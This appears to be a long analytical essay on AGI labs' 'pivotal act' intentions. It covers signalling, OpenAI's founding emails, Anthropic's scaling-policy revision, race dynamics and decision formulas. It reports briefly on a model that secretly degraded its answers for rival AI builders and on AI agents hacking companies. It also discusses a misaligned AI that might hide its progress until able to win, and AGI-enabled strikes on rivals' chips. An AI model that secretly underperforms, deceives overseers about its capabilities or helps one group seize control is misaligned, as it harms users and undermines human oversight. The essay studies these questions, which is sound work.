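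The G20 includes both the United States and China, whose leaders had already talked about keeping humans in control, so the compact is easier to imagine than a halt. But it does not limit how capable AI may become or penalize governments that refuse to sign, so it is far from a pivotal outcome. Its independent checks could still help with a later treaty, because inspectors who had spent several years inside AI companies would find it easier to verify a limit. The compact would become part of a pivotal process only if governments agreed to such a treaty.

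A treaty that did limit AI would raise Yudkowsky's question about countries that refuse. In a March 2023 article in TIME, he answered it by calling on governments to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre with an airstrike. An attack under a treaty would differ from a company's surprise attack on the world's chips, because the country would know the rule in advance and could avoid the strike by obeying it. But a country that had never signed might see little difference, and if it had nuclear weapons, the other governments might not dare to enforce the rule.

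## Do stated intentions change what others do?

An AGI company may or may not plan to stop its rivals, and it can say that it does or that it doesn't. The rivals hear only the statement, so they have to guess which of four situations they are in:

| | Says it plans to stop its rivals | Says it has no such plan |
|---|---|---|
| **Has a plan** | Rivals get a warning and can race, hide their hardware or call in governments | Rivals may relax until the plan leaks or succeeds |
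| **Has no plan** | Rivals prepare for an attack that isn't coming | Rivals could safely relax, but can't be sure of it |

Few companies would gain by announcing a plan to attack rival AGI projects, since this would only help their rivals prepare. An exception is a company that promises to spare anyone who stops building AGI, because its rivals could then avoid the attack by stopping.

Denials are harder to interpret, because a company has the same reason to deny a plan whether or not it has one.

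### Why a denial is cheap

Economists and political scientists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it. Suppose rivals think there is a 10% chance that a company has a plan. If the company would deny having one whether or not it did, a denial should leave their estimate at 10%. Even if one in twenty companies with a plan would admit to it, a denial should lower the estimate only to about 9.5%.

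Cheap talk can work when people want the same thing. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road both want to avoid a crash, so each can believe the other's hand signal. The two sides in a trust dilemma also share a goal, since both do best if both hold back. But with Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, a country that races gets 2 if its rival holds back and only 1 if the rival races too. It would therefore promise restraint even if it planned to race, to get the rival to hold back. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this point about such games in 1990.

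*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) suggests judging a company's signals of good intent partly by their "fakeability", or how easily the company could send them without following through. A denial that the company plans a pivotal act is easy to fake, because the company only has to do nothing visible until it has an AGI.

### Signals that cost something

A more convincing signal is one that a dishonest company would not want to send. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a study by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes four kinds of costly signal and gives examples from AI. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask whether the same four could reassure other countries that the United States would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Their answers are mostly discouraging:

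| Signal | When the sender pays | CSET's examples | Would it prove restraint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | Public commitments to test AI models | Only if the penalty exceeds what an aggressor would gain |
| Sunk costs | At once, whatever it does later | Licensing rules, large investments in testing facilities | No, an aggressor would pay too |
| Installment costs | Over time, whatever it does | Tracking the use of AI chips in data centres | No, for the same reason |
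| Reducible costs | At once, but it can recover them through its later actions | More interpretable AI models | Possibly, if the sum is large enough |

Sunk costs fail to show that a company is peaceful, because a company that plans to take control can gain more from being trusted. Suppose that being left alone until it has an AGI is worth 10 to a peaceful company and 50 to one that plans to take control. Both would spend 8 on testing facilities if that would win their rivals' trust, but only the company planning to take control would spend 20.

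A penalty for attacking doesn't affect the peaceful company, so it better separates that company from one that would attack. But the penalty has to be larger than the gain from the attack, which here is at least 40. Patell and Guest call the difficulty of arranging such a penalty the power shift problem. A fine that looks enormous today might be trivial to the owner of an AGI that had made the economy many times larger. Damage to the owner's reputation would not matter much either if the owner no longer needed anyone's cooperation.

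They also describe a type shift problem. Signals show what a government wants now, but officials and their aims change. A government may sincerely reject domination while it is out of reach, then change its mind once domination becomes possible. The same could happen to a company, whose board can replace its chief executive in a weekend.

The most convincing option is to give up the ability to attack. In principle, a developer could build AI systems that lack dangerous capabilities, or that refuse to use them even when their owner asks. The guarantee would have to cover indirect routes too, since a generally capable AI could help invent a weapon through ordinary research or help build a successor without the restrictions. Rivals would have to check every system they knew about and make sure that no others existed. Anyone holding a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour,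 can easily undo its training to refuse. But a restriction that nobody could undo would be dangerous, because developers may need to correct an AI whose goals turn out to be wrong.

Reassurance has a better chance of working if rivals are uncertain to begin with. Suppose China thinks there is a 50% chance that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, a 40% chance that the United States would be the first to get it, and a 50% chance that the United States would then use it to destroy the Chinese state. China would put the overall risk at 10%. If American promises and inspections lowered its estimate of the chance of such use to 30%, the overall risk would fall to 6%, which might be enough to dissuade China from attacking. Patell and Guest therefore think that several imperfect measures might work together even if none would work alone.

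### When the capability is visible

A company's denial is least useful when everyone can see what its systems can do. Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, argues that general-purpose AI models make intentions hard to read because a state can easily turn a civilian model to military use. Similarly, a company might build a model that finds software flaws solely to sell security tools, but its competitors would still know that the model could find flaws in their own software.

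In April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release publicly because it was so good at hacking. According to DGI's *The Deferral Trap*, the company gave selected technology partners access so they could strengthen their defences first. This was a more informative signal than a promise, because Anthropic gave up sales and helped others protect themselves. But Anthropic still had the model, so a competitor that was not among the partners learned from the same announcement that Anthropic was being careful and that it had a powerful means of attack.

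CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* points out that a developer has to choose whether, how and through which channels to reveal a capability. Showing a dangerous system to a government laboratory first might alarm competitors less than a public demonstration, though it might alarm other governments more.

Even a believable denial covers only what the company's people intend. The commenter who thought an aligned AGI might act regardless of what its makers wanted also expected other labs to plan for that possibility. If those labs do, they will want to know how the AGI will behave, and they will not be able to settle that from a statement by its makers.

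### Should people talk about pivotal acts openly?

Critch wrote *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* partly to discourage what he calls ambiguous joking, such as saying that a lab should melt all the chip factories once it has AGI. He warned that as AI advances, such jokes have "the potential to really freak people out".

A rough calculation shows how less joking about pivotal acts would change what rivals infer. Suppose 10% of labs have a real plan and somebody lets it slip at half of them, while somebody at 20% of the other labs makes the same remark as a joke. A rival that overhears the remark should then put the chance of a real plan at about 22%. If only 2% of the other labs produced such jokes, the chance would be about 74%. There would be many fewer false alarms, but listeners would have good reason to take the remaining remarks seriously. That would help people learn the truth, but it would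 also make anybody who still discusses pivotal acts in earnest look more like a plotter.

Bensinger objects to this taboo. He argued that stigma might slightly improve the odds in worlds where no pivotal act is necessary, while worsening them in worlds where one is.

A critic replied to Bensinger that the stigma depends on the audience. The wider public would probably be suspicious of many of these proposals if they paid attention. The critic thought belief in pivotal acts was closer to orthodoxy on LessWrong, where people dismissed gentler proposals as unworkable or too optimistic. Reducing the stigma might therefore help a government adviser speak freely while making LessWrong more one-sided.

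Yudkowsky defends bluntness for a different reason. A concrete example like burning all the GPUs at least lets other people see what they are objecting to. He referred Critch to George Orwell's essay on political language, but he did not name the act he actually preferred.

A commenter under *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* who was otherwise fairly sympathetic to advocates of pivotal acts wrote that urging labs to act alone, without having much influence over them, may produce "the worst of both worlds", because the talk does harm and nobody is in a position to act on it. By this standard, a researcher who studies when a pivotal act might be justified does less damage than one who encourages a particular company to attempt one.

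Bensinger and Critch could largely agree on an arrangement in which people who do not build AGI discuss pivotal acts plainly, while developers avoid joking about them and state who would have to approve any action against another project. This would be difficult in practice because theorists and developers attend the same events and sometimes swap jobs, so an outsider may not know which of them is speaking.

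### What OpenAI's founders feared

The best-documented case of AI developers reacting to a rival's supposed intentions is the founding of OpenAI. Many of the founders' messages became public through Musk's lawsuit against the company. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection on LessWrong, includes an email Altman sent Musk on 25 May 2015, when Google already owned DeepMind, which Hassabis ran. Altman wrote that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible. If so, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first", and he suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI".

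In February 2016 Elon Musk told his colleagues that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He said it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In September 2017 Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, who founded OpenAI with Musk and others, wrote to him that its goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship" and that they shared his concern that DeepMind's Demis Hassabis could create one. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified* recounts that in February 2018 Shivon Zilis, who later joined OpenAI's board, urged Musk to find a way to "slow Demis down". Musk doubted that he could do so meaningfully.

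These messages show what the founders told each other they feared, not that DeepMind planned to rule anything. Nando de Freitas, then a senior researcher at DeepMind, called most of their claims about the company "absolute rubbish", according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk vs. OpenAI is "beyond any HBO show"* (2024). He said that DeepMind's staff were simply scientists who had opened their laboratories to Musk and others, who then abused this openness. De Freitas was loyal to his former colleagues and could not speak for everything Hassabis had in mind. But if he is right, DeepMind's rivals still feared the company after seeing much of its work from the inside.

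The step from this fear to a race is an inference, but Altman's email of May 2015 supports it well, since he gave Google's position as a reason to start a competing project. PC Gamer also quotes an undated note, which it attributes to Altman, that mentions "race dynamics" with Hassabis and adds, "gotta get there first". Critch later expected frightened labs to think in almost the same words. But the note's writer had other motives too, since it also includes the remark that "being the Kings of AI is not so bad". Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (2026) describes how the trial strengthened public suspicion that money, power and personal rivalry drive these companies more than ideals do.

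OpenAI and DeepMind each seem to have treated the other's hiring as an attack, although competition for staff is ordinary business. On the day OpenAI launched, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind would make everyone at OpenAI huge counteroffers the next day "to try to kill it". He proposed raising each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year.

The emails also show a clear gap between OpenAI's stated and actual intentions. OpenAI publicly presented itself as an organisation that would spread AI technology widely. On 2 January 2016 Sutskever told the other leaders that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He wrote that sharing everything was still right for the time being, partly because it helped with recruitment. Musk answered, "Yup." The plan was not wholly secret, since two months later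 Brockman drafted an answer for *Wired* which said that giving research away might not always be best. But a rival that inferred OpenAI's plans from its name would have misjudged them.

### "Despite current intent to the contrary"

In 2017, Musk wanted to lead the for-profit company that OpenAI's founders were planning and to hold a controlling stake in it, but he said that he did not want to control the final AGI. Sutskever and Brockman replied that the negotiation had shown them that "absolute control is extremely important to you", according to ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*. They feared that he would keep his control as the company approached AGI "despite current intent to the contrary", as quoted in Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*.

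This negotiation is a real example of the type shift problem. Sutskever and Brockman believed that Musk, even if he was sincere, might change his mind once he had the power, and they gave more weight to what he asked for than to his stated intentions. Musk replied that he had "had enough" and threatened to stop funding them. He left the board in 2018 and later founded xAI, so their attempt to avoid a possible dictator helped to produce another competitor.

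The testimony at the 2026 trial resolved little. Altman told the court that the founders felt no single person should control AGI, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). Brockman asked in his journals whether the founders really wanted to be the people who brought Musk "to control of the AGI", as Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* reports. Both accounts agree with the 2017 emails, though Altman gave his while defending himself against a lawsuit.

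Elon Musk, who had donated $38 million to OpenAI, sued it, claiming that its leaders had betrayed its charitable purpose. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) explains that the case turned partly on whether the founders' early messages had created a formal charitable trust. The jury decided after two hours that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed his claims (OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The outcome shows that anyone relying on an AI company's founding promises needs to sue promptly, but it doesn't settle whether or how far a court will enforce them.

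### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its Charter, a statement of principles from April 2018, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. OpenAI made this promise, which is close to the opposite of a pivotal act, because it worried that a race late in AGI's development would leave no time for safety precautions.

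In the race models, a believable promise of this kind should reduce the danger. The leader could slow down without fearing that OpenAI would overtake it, and OpenAI would have some part in the result even if it came second. But a rival would have been unwise to slow down in the hope of receiving help, because it had no way to enforce the promise. OpenAI decides for itself which projects share its values and how close they are to building AGI, and the Charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements.

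This also makes it hard to tell whether anyone has relied on the promise. A company that took fewer risks because of it would have had no reason to say so, and an employee might have joined OpenAI partly for that reason without telling anyone. The closest thing to a test was in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and, according to press reports at the time, approached Anthropic about a merger. Anthropic declined. The board was responding to a crisis over who should run OpenAI, and there is no good reason to think the Charter's trigger had been met.

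OpenAI's conduct in 2026 fits poorly with the idea that it is waiting to assist a worthy rival. In September, Pachocki explained that the company works on self-improving AI to stay at the frontier. OpenAI has called for all developers to slow down together, which is different from offering to help one of them finish.

Herbst (2026) argues in *The Clause That Can’t Fire* that the AI companies race because they fear each other, and that the danger of the technology has added to this older fear without replacing it. If so, OpenAI's promise has a weakness, because it applies only to a project that OpenAI trusts, and each company tends to think of itself as the one that can be trusted with the technology.

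### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made a more definite promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which committed it to pause the training of more powerful models, or delay their release, whenever its safety measures fell behind the models' abilities. In the terms of *Decoding Intentions*, this promise tied Anthropic's hands, because the company would lose trust by breaking it.

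The promise was never quite unconditional, because the policy allowed for revision. Its second version also said that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor had reached a dangerous level without equivalent ones, as long as the extra risk from Anthropic was small. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government for regulation.

Version 3, which Live in the Future dates to 24 February 2026, went much further by replacing the commitment to stop with public goals and promises to disclose risks. Anthropic no longer promises to hold back from a dangerous threshold it would be the first to reach, unless other developers make explicit commitments of their own.

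Anthropic changed its commitments mainly because it judged that the world would not be safer if it stopped alone while less careful companies continued. Holden Karnofsky, who joined after the original commitments were made and argued for changing them, thought it was a mistake to set specific rules years ahead with so little information. Sam Bowman, a researcher at the company, said Anthropic had expected a better environment for policy and coordination than it found.

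Critics replied that people had relied on the old policy, and some of their evidence is in writing. When someone complained that the first version did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, answered that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read it. After the revision, he said he had been describing the conditions without promising that they would never change. Other evidence rests on the memory of Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong. He says Anthropic employees told him privately more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

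Others say Anthropic had changed course before. *Decoding Intentions* had praised the company for delaying its chatbot Claude until another company had released something similar, as a sign that it would not join a frantic race. Ruben Bloom, who works with Habryka, recalls employees telling him in 2022 that Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. He says that when it did, they pointed to the scaling policy as the reason to trust it, and then the policy changed too.

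It is harder to show what people would have done without these assurances. Some say they considered them when deciding whether to work for Anthropic or support it, and critics may have held back criticism. A commenter sympathetic to the company distinguished three things that listeners easily confuse: a current intention, a commitment that extreme events might override, and a solemn vow. Anthropic's lawyers could reasonably describe the policy as the second, but some of its staff seem to have let people believe it was closer to a vow.

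The original policy influenced other developers. Anthropic credits it with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks, and laws in California and New York now require something similar. A company that moves first in a trust dilemma hopes others will follow. These companies followed by writing frameworks, but not on the most important point, since the policy led to no agreement to pause.

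The penalty for breaking the promise also seems to have been small. The headlines were unfavourable, and some former supporters say they will discount Anthropic's future promises. Yet Live in the Future reports that the company raised $65 billion in May, three months after the revision. In June two of its leaders called for a coordinated global slowdown. *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* accuses Anthropic and OpenAI of making vague statements about risk that please opposing audiences and commit the companies to nothing.

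The new policy has some merit as a signal. A sincere player in a trust dilemma should say "we will hold back if you will", because a promise that everyone expects a company to break does not help its rivals. Announcing the change before a crisis was also more honest than abandoning the earlier commitment during one. But critics now have less reason to believe the company would keep its side of the offer, since the earlier commitment lasted less than two and a half years under ordinary commercial pressure. A promise never to use an AGI against competitors would have to survive much greater pressure.

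### Racing against someone who isn't racing

People can also respond to an intention that nobody has. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction* examines the largely American story of a race with China. In 2024, for example, a commission advising the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Rendall and colleagues quote Meta's Mark Zuckerberg calling in August 2026 for actions that speed up American innovation and "slow geopolitical rivals".

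There is little public evidence that such statements have made China race, but they could still influence how China interprets American companies. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military analysts responded to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players at Go. The analysts repeatedly linked DeepMind's abilities to the power of the American state, although the company was based in London and AlphaGo only played a board game. If they interpreted a Go program this way, a promise of restraint from an American company would not reassure them unless the US government made one too.

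Haydn Belfield, who studies global catastrophic risks, examines two older cases in *Are you really in a race? The Cautionary Tales of Szilárd and Ellsberg* (2022). The physicist Leo Szilárd feared that Nazi Germany would build an atomic bomb, and in 1939 he helped persuade President Roosevelt to take the danger seriously. By 1942 the German army had decided that a bomb was too distant to be worth a major effort. The Americans did not know this and built theirs as fast as they could.

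Daniel Ellsberg worked on nuclear strategy at RAND in the late 1950s, when many of his colleagues believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. In 1961, when the United States had about forty intercontinental missiles, he learned of a new intelligence estimate, based largely on satellite photographs, that the Soviet Union had four.

Both men had reason to worry, since the Germans had excellent physicists and the Soviet Union had launched the first satellite. But the supposed rivals differed in what they said. Germany kept its decision secret, and nobody in Washington would have believed a Nazi denial. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the American mistake by boasting that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, a capability they did not have. His boasts helped to justify the large American build-up that his country then faced.

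Silence can also reveal a plan. Szilárd had urged physicists to stop publishing on nuclear fission so that Germany could not use their results. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals no longer contained papers on the subject. He concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin urging that the Soviet Union build one too. An AI company that suddenly stopped publishing, or forbade its staff to discuss what they would do with an AGI, might prompt a similar guess.

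In both of Belfield's cases, people learned the truth from inspection, not from statements. Allied investigators who followed the armies into Europe found in late 1944 that Germany had no bomb, and satellites settled the question of the missiles. By then the American projects had become hard to stop. Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project once it was clear that Germany had no bomb to deter, but almost everyone else stayed. Late reassurance may therefore fail to stop a race even when it is true.

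### No leading lab has declared a pivotal act

These cases are only indirect evidence. No leading AI company has announced that it will use an AGI to shut down the others, so nobody has seen how rivals would respond, which would settle the question. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch wrote that no successful lab was oriented towards a pivotal act, "at least not all on their own", but the lack of such announcements adds little support to his claim.

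The closest example is OpenAI's early history. Its founders feared one organisation controlling the world through AGI, and they started a rival project even though DeepMind had not declared any such intention. This supports Critch's claim that fear of another group's intentions can encourage a race. It also suggests that disowning a pivotal act might achieve less than he hoped, since the founders judged both DeepMind and Musk mainly by their potential power. A declaration would probably have a larger effect than a denial, because a company would make a declaration only if it had a plan, was bluffing or was joking.

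A small episode in June 2026 gives some idea of how people react when a developer does act against possible competitors. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard that lowered the quality of its work when it detected someone building frontier AI infrastructure, such as a system for training large models. According to Mentat's *The invisible downgrade*, users would see no sign of this, but Anthropic had mentioned it in the model's system card, and researchers found the passage within hours. The company reversed the policy within two days. Tokenfeed's *Anthropic got caught quietly nerfing its rivals* adds that it apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make any future measures visible.

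Both are brief secondary accounts, and making a chatbot give worse answers is far less drastic than melting a data centre. Still, Anthropic had disclosed that the measure existed, though it hid each use, and the disclosure let people object in time to change it. Their objections worked because Anthropic still needed its customers and its reputation, which a company ready to carry out a pivotal act might not need.

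## How do the two sides weigh these costs against the danger of unaligned AGI?

Critch lists the harms of planning a pivotal act, but he doesn't compare them with the danger that the act might remove. Wentworth rightly objected that listing one strategy's problems cannot show that another is better. A proper comparison also has to include the effects of intending the act, as Critch argued. Another commenter thought Critch's arguments were all true to some degree, but had not seen anybody work out how they balance.

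Wentworth estimates that aiming to act unilaterally makes success more likely by "multiple orders of magnitude", which means at least a hundredfold. This is largely a claim about governments. Since no probability can exceed 100%, the estimate implies that a joint attempt has at most a 1% chance of success, so nobody who gives a treaty even a 5% chance can accept it. The commenter who wanted the arithmetic also found it odd that everyone agrees the problem looks nearly impossible, yet finds other people's ideas more impossible than their own.

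### How likely does success have to be?

A simple formula can show what the disagreement turns on. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers, and neither side proposed it. Let a good future be worth 1 and extinction 0, and define four quantities:

- S is the chance of a good future if nobody plans a pivotal act.
- d is the amount by which the plan's side effects, such as distrust and racing, lower that chance.
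- q is the chance that the plan succeeds.
- v is the value of the world after a successful act.

Without the plan, the expected value is S. With it, the act succeeds with probability q and produces a world worth v. Otherwise humanity has to rely on its other hopes, which the side effects have reduced to S − d. The expected value is then qv + (1 − q)(S − d), and the plan is worthwhile if this is more than S. Rearranging gives:

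q(v − S + d) > d

The plan costs d whether or not it works. Success lifts the world from S − d to v, a gain of v − S + d, and q has to be large enough for the expected gain to repay the cost. For a pessimist and an optimist, the minimum chances of success might be:

| | S | d | Minimum q if v = 1 | Minimum q if v = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 0.05 | 0.02 | 2% | 3% |
| Optimist | 0.8 | 0.05 | 20% | None is enough |

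A value of 0.7 might describe a world that survives but where one group rules by force. The pessimist would still gladly accept that world. The optimist would reject the plan even if it were certain to work, because they already expect a value of 0.8 without it.

The side effects can't lower the other approaches' chance of success below zero, so if S is 0.05, d is at most 0.05. With v = 1, the pessimist then never needs the act to have more than a 5% chance of success in order to favor it. Critch could prove every harm on his list and still not persuade a pessimist who gives the act a 6% chance. He would have to show that other approaches are more promising, that the resulting world would be bad, or that the act is less likely to work. A pessimist should therefore worry most about his warning that the side effects might prevent the act from happening.

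### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that a failed attempt does no harm beyond the side effects of planning it. But a failed strike on the world's chips could start a nuclear war, or the AI carrying it out could turn out to be unaligned. If c is the chance that the attempt itself ends in extinction, the condition becomes:

q(v − S + d) > d + c(S − d)

With v = 1 and c = 10%, the minimum chance of success the pessimist needs rises only from 2.1% to 2.4%, while the optimist's rises from 20% to 50%. At c = 30%, the pessimist needs 3%, and even certain success would not be enough for the optimist. This helps explain why Yudkowsky would accept an AGI with nearly even odds of killing more than a billion people, since someone who expects everybody to die anyway has little to lose by gambling.

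It also makes mistaken pessimism dangerous. Suppose a group believes the pessimist's figures and has a plan with a 10% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing extinction. By those figures, the plan would raise the value of the future from 0.05 to about 0.12, a gain of about 0.07. If the optimist's figures are correct, the plan would instead lower it from 0.8 to 0.55, a loss of 0.25. The group should therefore act only if it is at least 79% confident in its pessimism.

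The formula compares the plan with having no plan, but Wentworth also asked for a comparison with a rival strategy. If the same people could instead raise S by 0.01 by working with governments, the right-hand side would increase by 0.01. The pessimist would then need about 3% and the optimist 24%.

The formula also gives no weight to consent. In a reply under *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, Critch said he had considered writing about the trade-off between doing the most good alone and preserving norms of coordination and consent. Someone who values those norms for their own sake would want an invasive act to do better than break even.

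### Placing the stated views

The philosopher Émile Torres cites two estimates of the danger. Toby Ord, who studies existential risk, puts the chance that unaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe within a century at about one in ten, while Yudkowsky puts the chance of annihilation above 95%. If these figures are roughly 1 − S, and d is 0.05 and v is 1, the required chance of success for a plan is 33% on Ord's estimate and no more than 5% on Yudkowsky's. The match is only rough because a forecast of the total risk already includes the effect of any pivotal acts the forecaster expects people to attempt.

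Critch's later estimates are grim, although he might seem to belong with the optimists. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI*, he gives a 35% chance of extinction from losing control of AI. *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* adds a 44% chance of a slower extinction beginning in the 2030s, in which companies gradually automate enough industries to sustain an economy without humans. That leaves at most a 21% chance of a good future.

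With d at 0.05, someone with these beliefs would need a 6% chance of success if a pivotal act removed both dangers. If it prevented only the loss of control, the survivors would still face the slower danger, and their chance of a good future would be 0.21/0.65, or about 32%. With v at 0.32, the act would need a 31% chance of success. Critch doesn't make this argument. A permanent ban on advanced chips might also stop much of the automation. Still, the calculation shows that a person can be very pessimistic about AI and have good reason to reject a pivotal act.

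A commenter under Critch's essay thought most supporters would admit that a pivotal act is unlikely to work but say regulation is even less likely to. The formula allows this position, since a 3% chance is enough for the pessimist. The commenter suspected that the low opinion of regulation came partly from the libertarian background of some founders of AI safety, and suggested that governments may not be as slow or incompetent as these people assume.

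In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Bensinger writes that a large majority of humanity's hope lies in somebody executing a pivotal act. The critic who gave planned acts a 2–5% chance of being the solution seems to have meant their share of the futures that go well. If v is 1, the plan breaks even when this share is q/S, which is 41% for the pessimist and 25% for the optimist. On these numbers, the critic should oppose the plan and Bensinger should support it, however likely each thinks doom is, because the critic's figure is well below both thresholds and Bensinger's is above both. Smaller side effects would lower the thresholds.

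Bensinger's plea to keep the option open is a weaker claim. He asks people who think there is only a 10% chance that humanity needs a pivotal act not to stigmatise the idea. If open discussion raised the chance of survival from 0 to 5% in the worlds that need an act, it would add half a percentage point overall. Stigma would add more than that if it raised the chance by just 0.6 points in the other 90% of worlds, so the 10% figure alone doesn't show that stigma is a mistake. But most of the harms Critch describes come from organisations that intend to act, and a public debate should cause far fewer of them. Bensinger's case is therefore stronger for discussing pivotal acts than for planning one.

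### Does AI improve in jumps or gradually?

Jan Kulveit's *Continuity Assumptions* (2022) traces many disagreements about AI safety to whether people expect sudden jumps. Kulveit distinguishes a jump from progress that is very fast but continuous. Continuous progress produces intermediate systems, such as an AI that has begun to deceive people but is bad at it. Developers who test for deception throughout training could catch it, learn from it, show others the evidence, and slow down or stop. If there is a jump, a method that works on weak systems may fail on strong ones without warning.

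Kulveit thinks gradual progress could still leave people powerless in a world they no longer understand, even if developers align each system almost perfectly. But he thinks gradual progress shifts attention from pivotal acts to "steering forces", such as profit or professional culture, that pull developers in a safer direction.

This belief affects several terms of the formula. If progress is gradual, S is higher because people probably get more than one try, and q is lower because no group has much of a lead. The side effects may also be larger, since rivals have longer to hear about the plan and react. A sudden jump would have the opposite effects. This may be why the two sides reach such different conclusions, although they agree that unaligned AGI could kill everyone.

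Bensinger expects a jump partly because of how general skills work. A machine that multiplies two-digit and four-digit numbers well can probably multiply three-digit numbers too. Likewise, he thinks it is easier to build an excellent AI physicist that could learn chemistry than one that never could. Humans did not evolve separate brain machinery for each science, or for science at all. He gave these examples in reply to the critic who suspected him of a general preference for sudden change, and said he merely lacks a strong presumption that everything is continuous.

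The origin of a belief is weak evidence of whether it is true. Bensinger's examples are good evidence that ability in one field spreads to others, but they don't show how fast the general ability will improve, since an AI could get better at all the sciences together slowly.

One commenter on Kulveit's post imagined a new algorithm that reaches a preschooler's level in a day and superintelligence the day after. This progress would be continuous, but too fast to help anybody. The commenter actually expected the change to take a year or two, but thought people would waste the time because competition would stop them from pausing. Kulveit answered that developers could stop at about human level, especially if a small disaster had already frightened them. Somebody else warned that a misaligned AI might pretend to have stopped improving at that level until it was strong enough to win.

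The order in which AI abilities arrive also matters. If an AI can kill everyone before any AI can help prevent this, slow progress takes people through the dangerous stage first. Kulveit would rather ensure that no single AI can ever kill everyone. His critic doubted this was possible, because people would have to prepare defences against plagues, nanotechnology, attacks on power grids and much else before an AI could use any of them. Laws and mistrust of their own AI systems would slow the defenders, but not an AI that had escaped control.

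Events in 2026 look more like a steep rise in danger than a sudden jump. AI agents hacked real companies, people survived and investigated, and OpenAI paused some of its work. This is evidence that visible failures can come before fatal ones. But it doesn't rule out a later jump, and the AI companies resumed their work.

### When several groups judge for themselves

The calculation so far assumes a single group. If several groups can each carry out a pivotal act, the one most optimistic about it will act, whatever the others conclude. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that this leads to too many harmful initiatives, even when everyone means well and their errors are unbiased.

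Suppose a pivotal act would lower humanity's chances by 2 percentage points. Several laboratories independently estimate its effect, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 2 points, and each acts if its estimate is positive. A single laboratory has a 16% chance of wrongly going ahead. With N laboratories, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.84^N, which is 29% for two, 58% for five and 82% for ten. A low estimate of S makes an act look better, so the laboratory that acts may well be the one most pessimistic about the alternatives.

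Bostrom and his co-authors give the physicist Joseph Rotblat as a possible historical example. In 1939 he realised that splitting uranium could start an explosive chain reaction, and at first he decided to tell nobody. After war broke out, he concluded that Germany was probably working on a bomb and told his colleagues. According to the paper, this started Britain's bomb project, though Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, also in Britain, separately came up with the idea of a practical bomb. Rotblat later came to believe that he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and his co-authors don't judge whether his decision was a mistake, but he made it sincerely, out of fear of a rival, and an AGI company might face a similar decision.

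One remedy comes from auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize, so sensible bidders bid less than their own estimate. Similarly, a laboratory can assume that its estimate is the highest and require a margin of safety before acting. In one version of the model, where the true value also varies with a standard deviation of 1, the best margin is 0.54 for two groups and 1 for four.

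Voting would help even more. In the example with five laboratories, a majority would wrongly approve the act only about 3% of the time. But Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among those able to act may be skewed, because people who thought the initiative harmful may never have developed the means. Laboratories that reject pivotal acts, for example, would not have designed chip-destroying machines. The vote would also leave out the billions of people the act would affect. Deferring to national law has a similar weakness, since the government most favourable to the act could allow it.

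The argument does not apply in every case:

- If the act would truly do good, having more groups able to perform it makes a good result more likely.
- If only one group can act, it may still be wrong, but the number of groups does not add to the risk.
- If all the groups make the same error because they have read the same arguments, five are no more likely to act wrongly than one, and a vote does not help.
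- If a group wants power for itself, advice about how to serve the common good will not restrain it.

The case for conformity is also weaker where other pressures already hold people back too much. The paper gives the example of past scholars, who were arguably far too deferential to authority, so a bias towards acting alone may have done some good. A company considering an invasive pivotal act would face strong restraining pressures, including criminal law and the risk of a military response. These might offset some of the bias towards acting, but they would have the least effect on a group the company had chosen for being willing to ignore them.

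By the same mathematics, joint action is more likely to fail when any one participant can block it. Suppose a treaty would raise humanity's chances by 2 points, but five governments must all ratify it. If their errors are like those of the laboratories, there is a 58% chance that at least one will wrongly refuse. A treaty that needed only three of the five would fail this way about 3% of the time, but would leave up to two governments free to continue building AGI.
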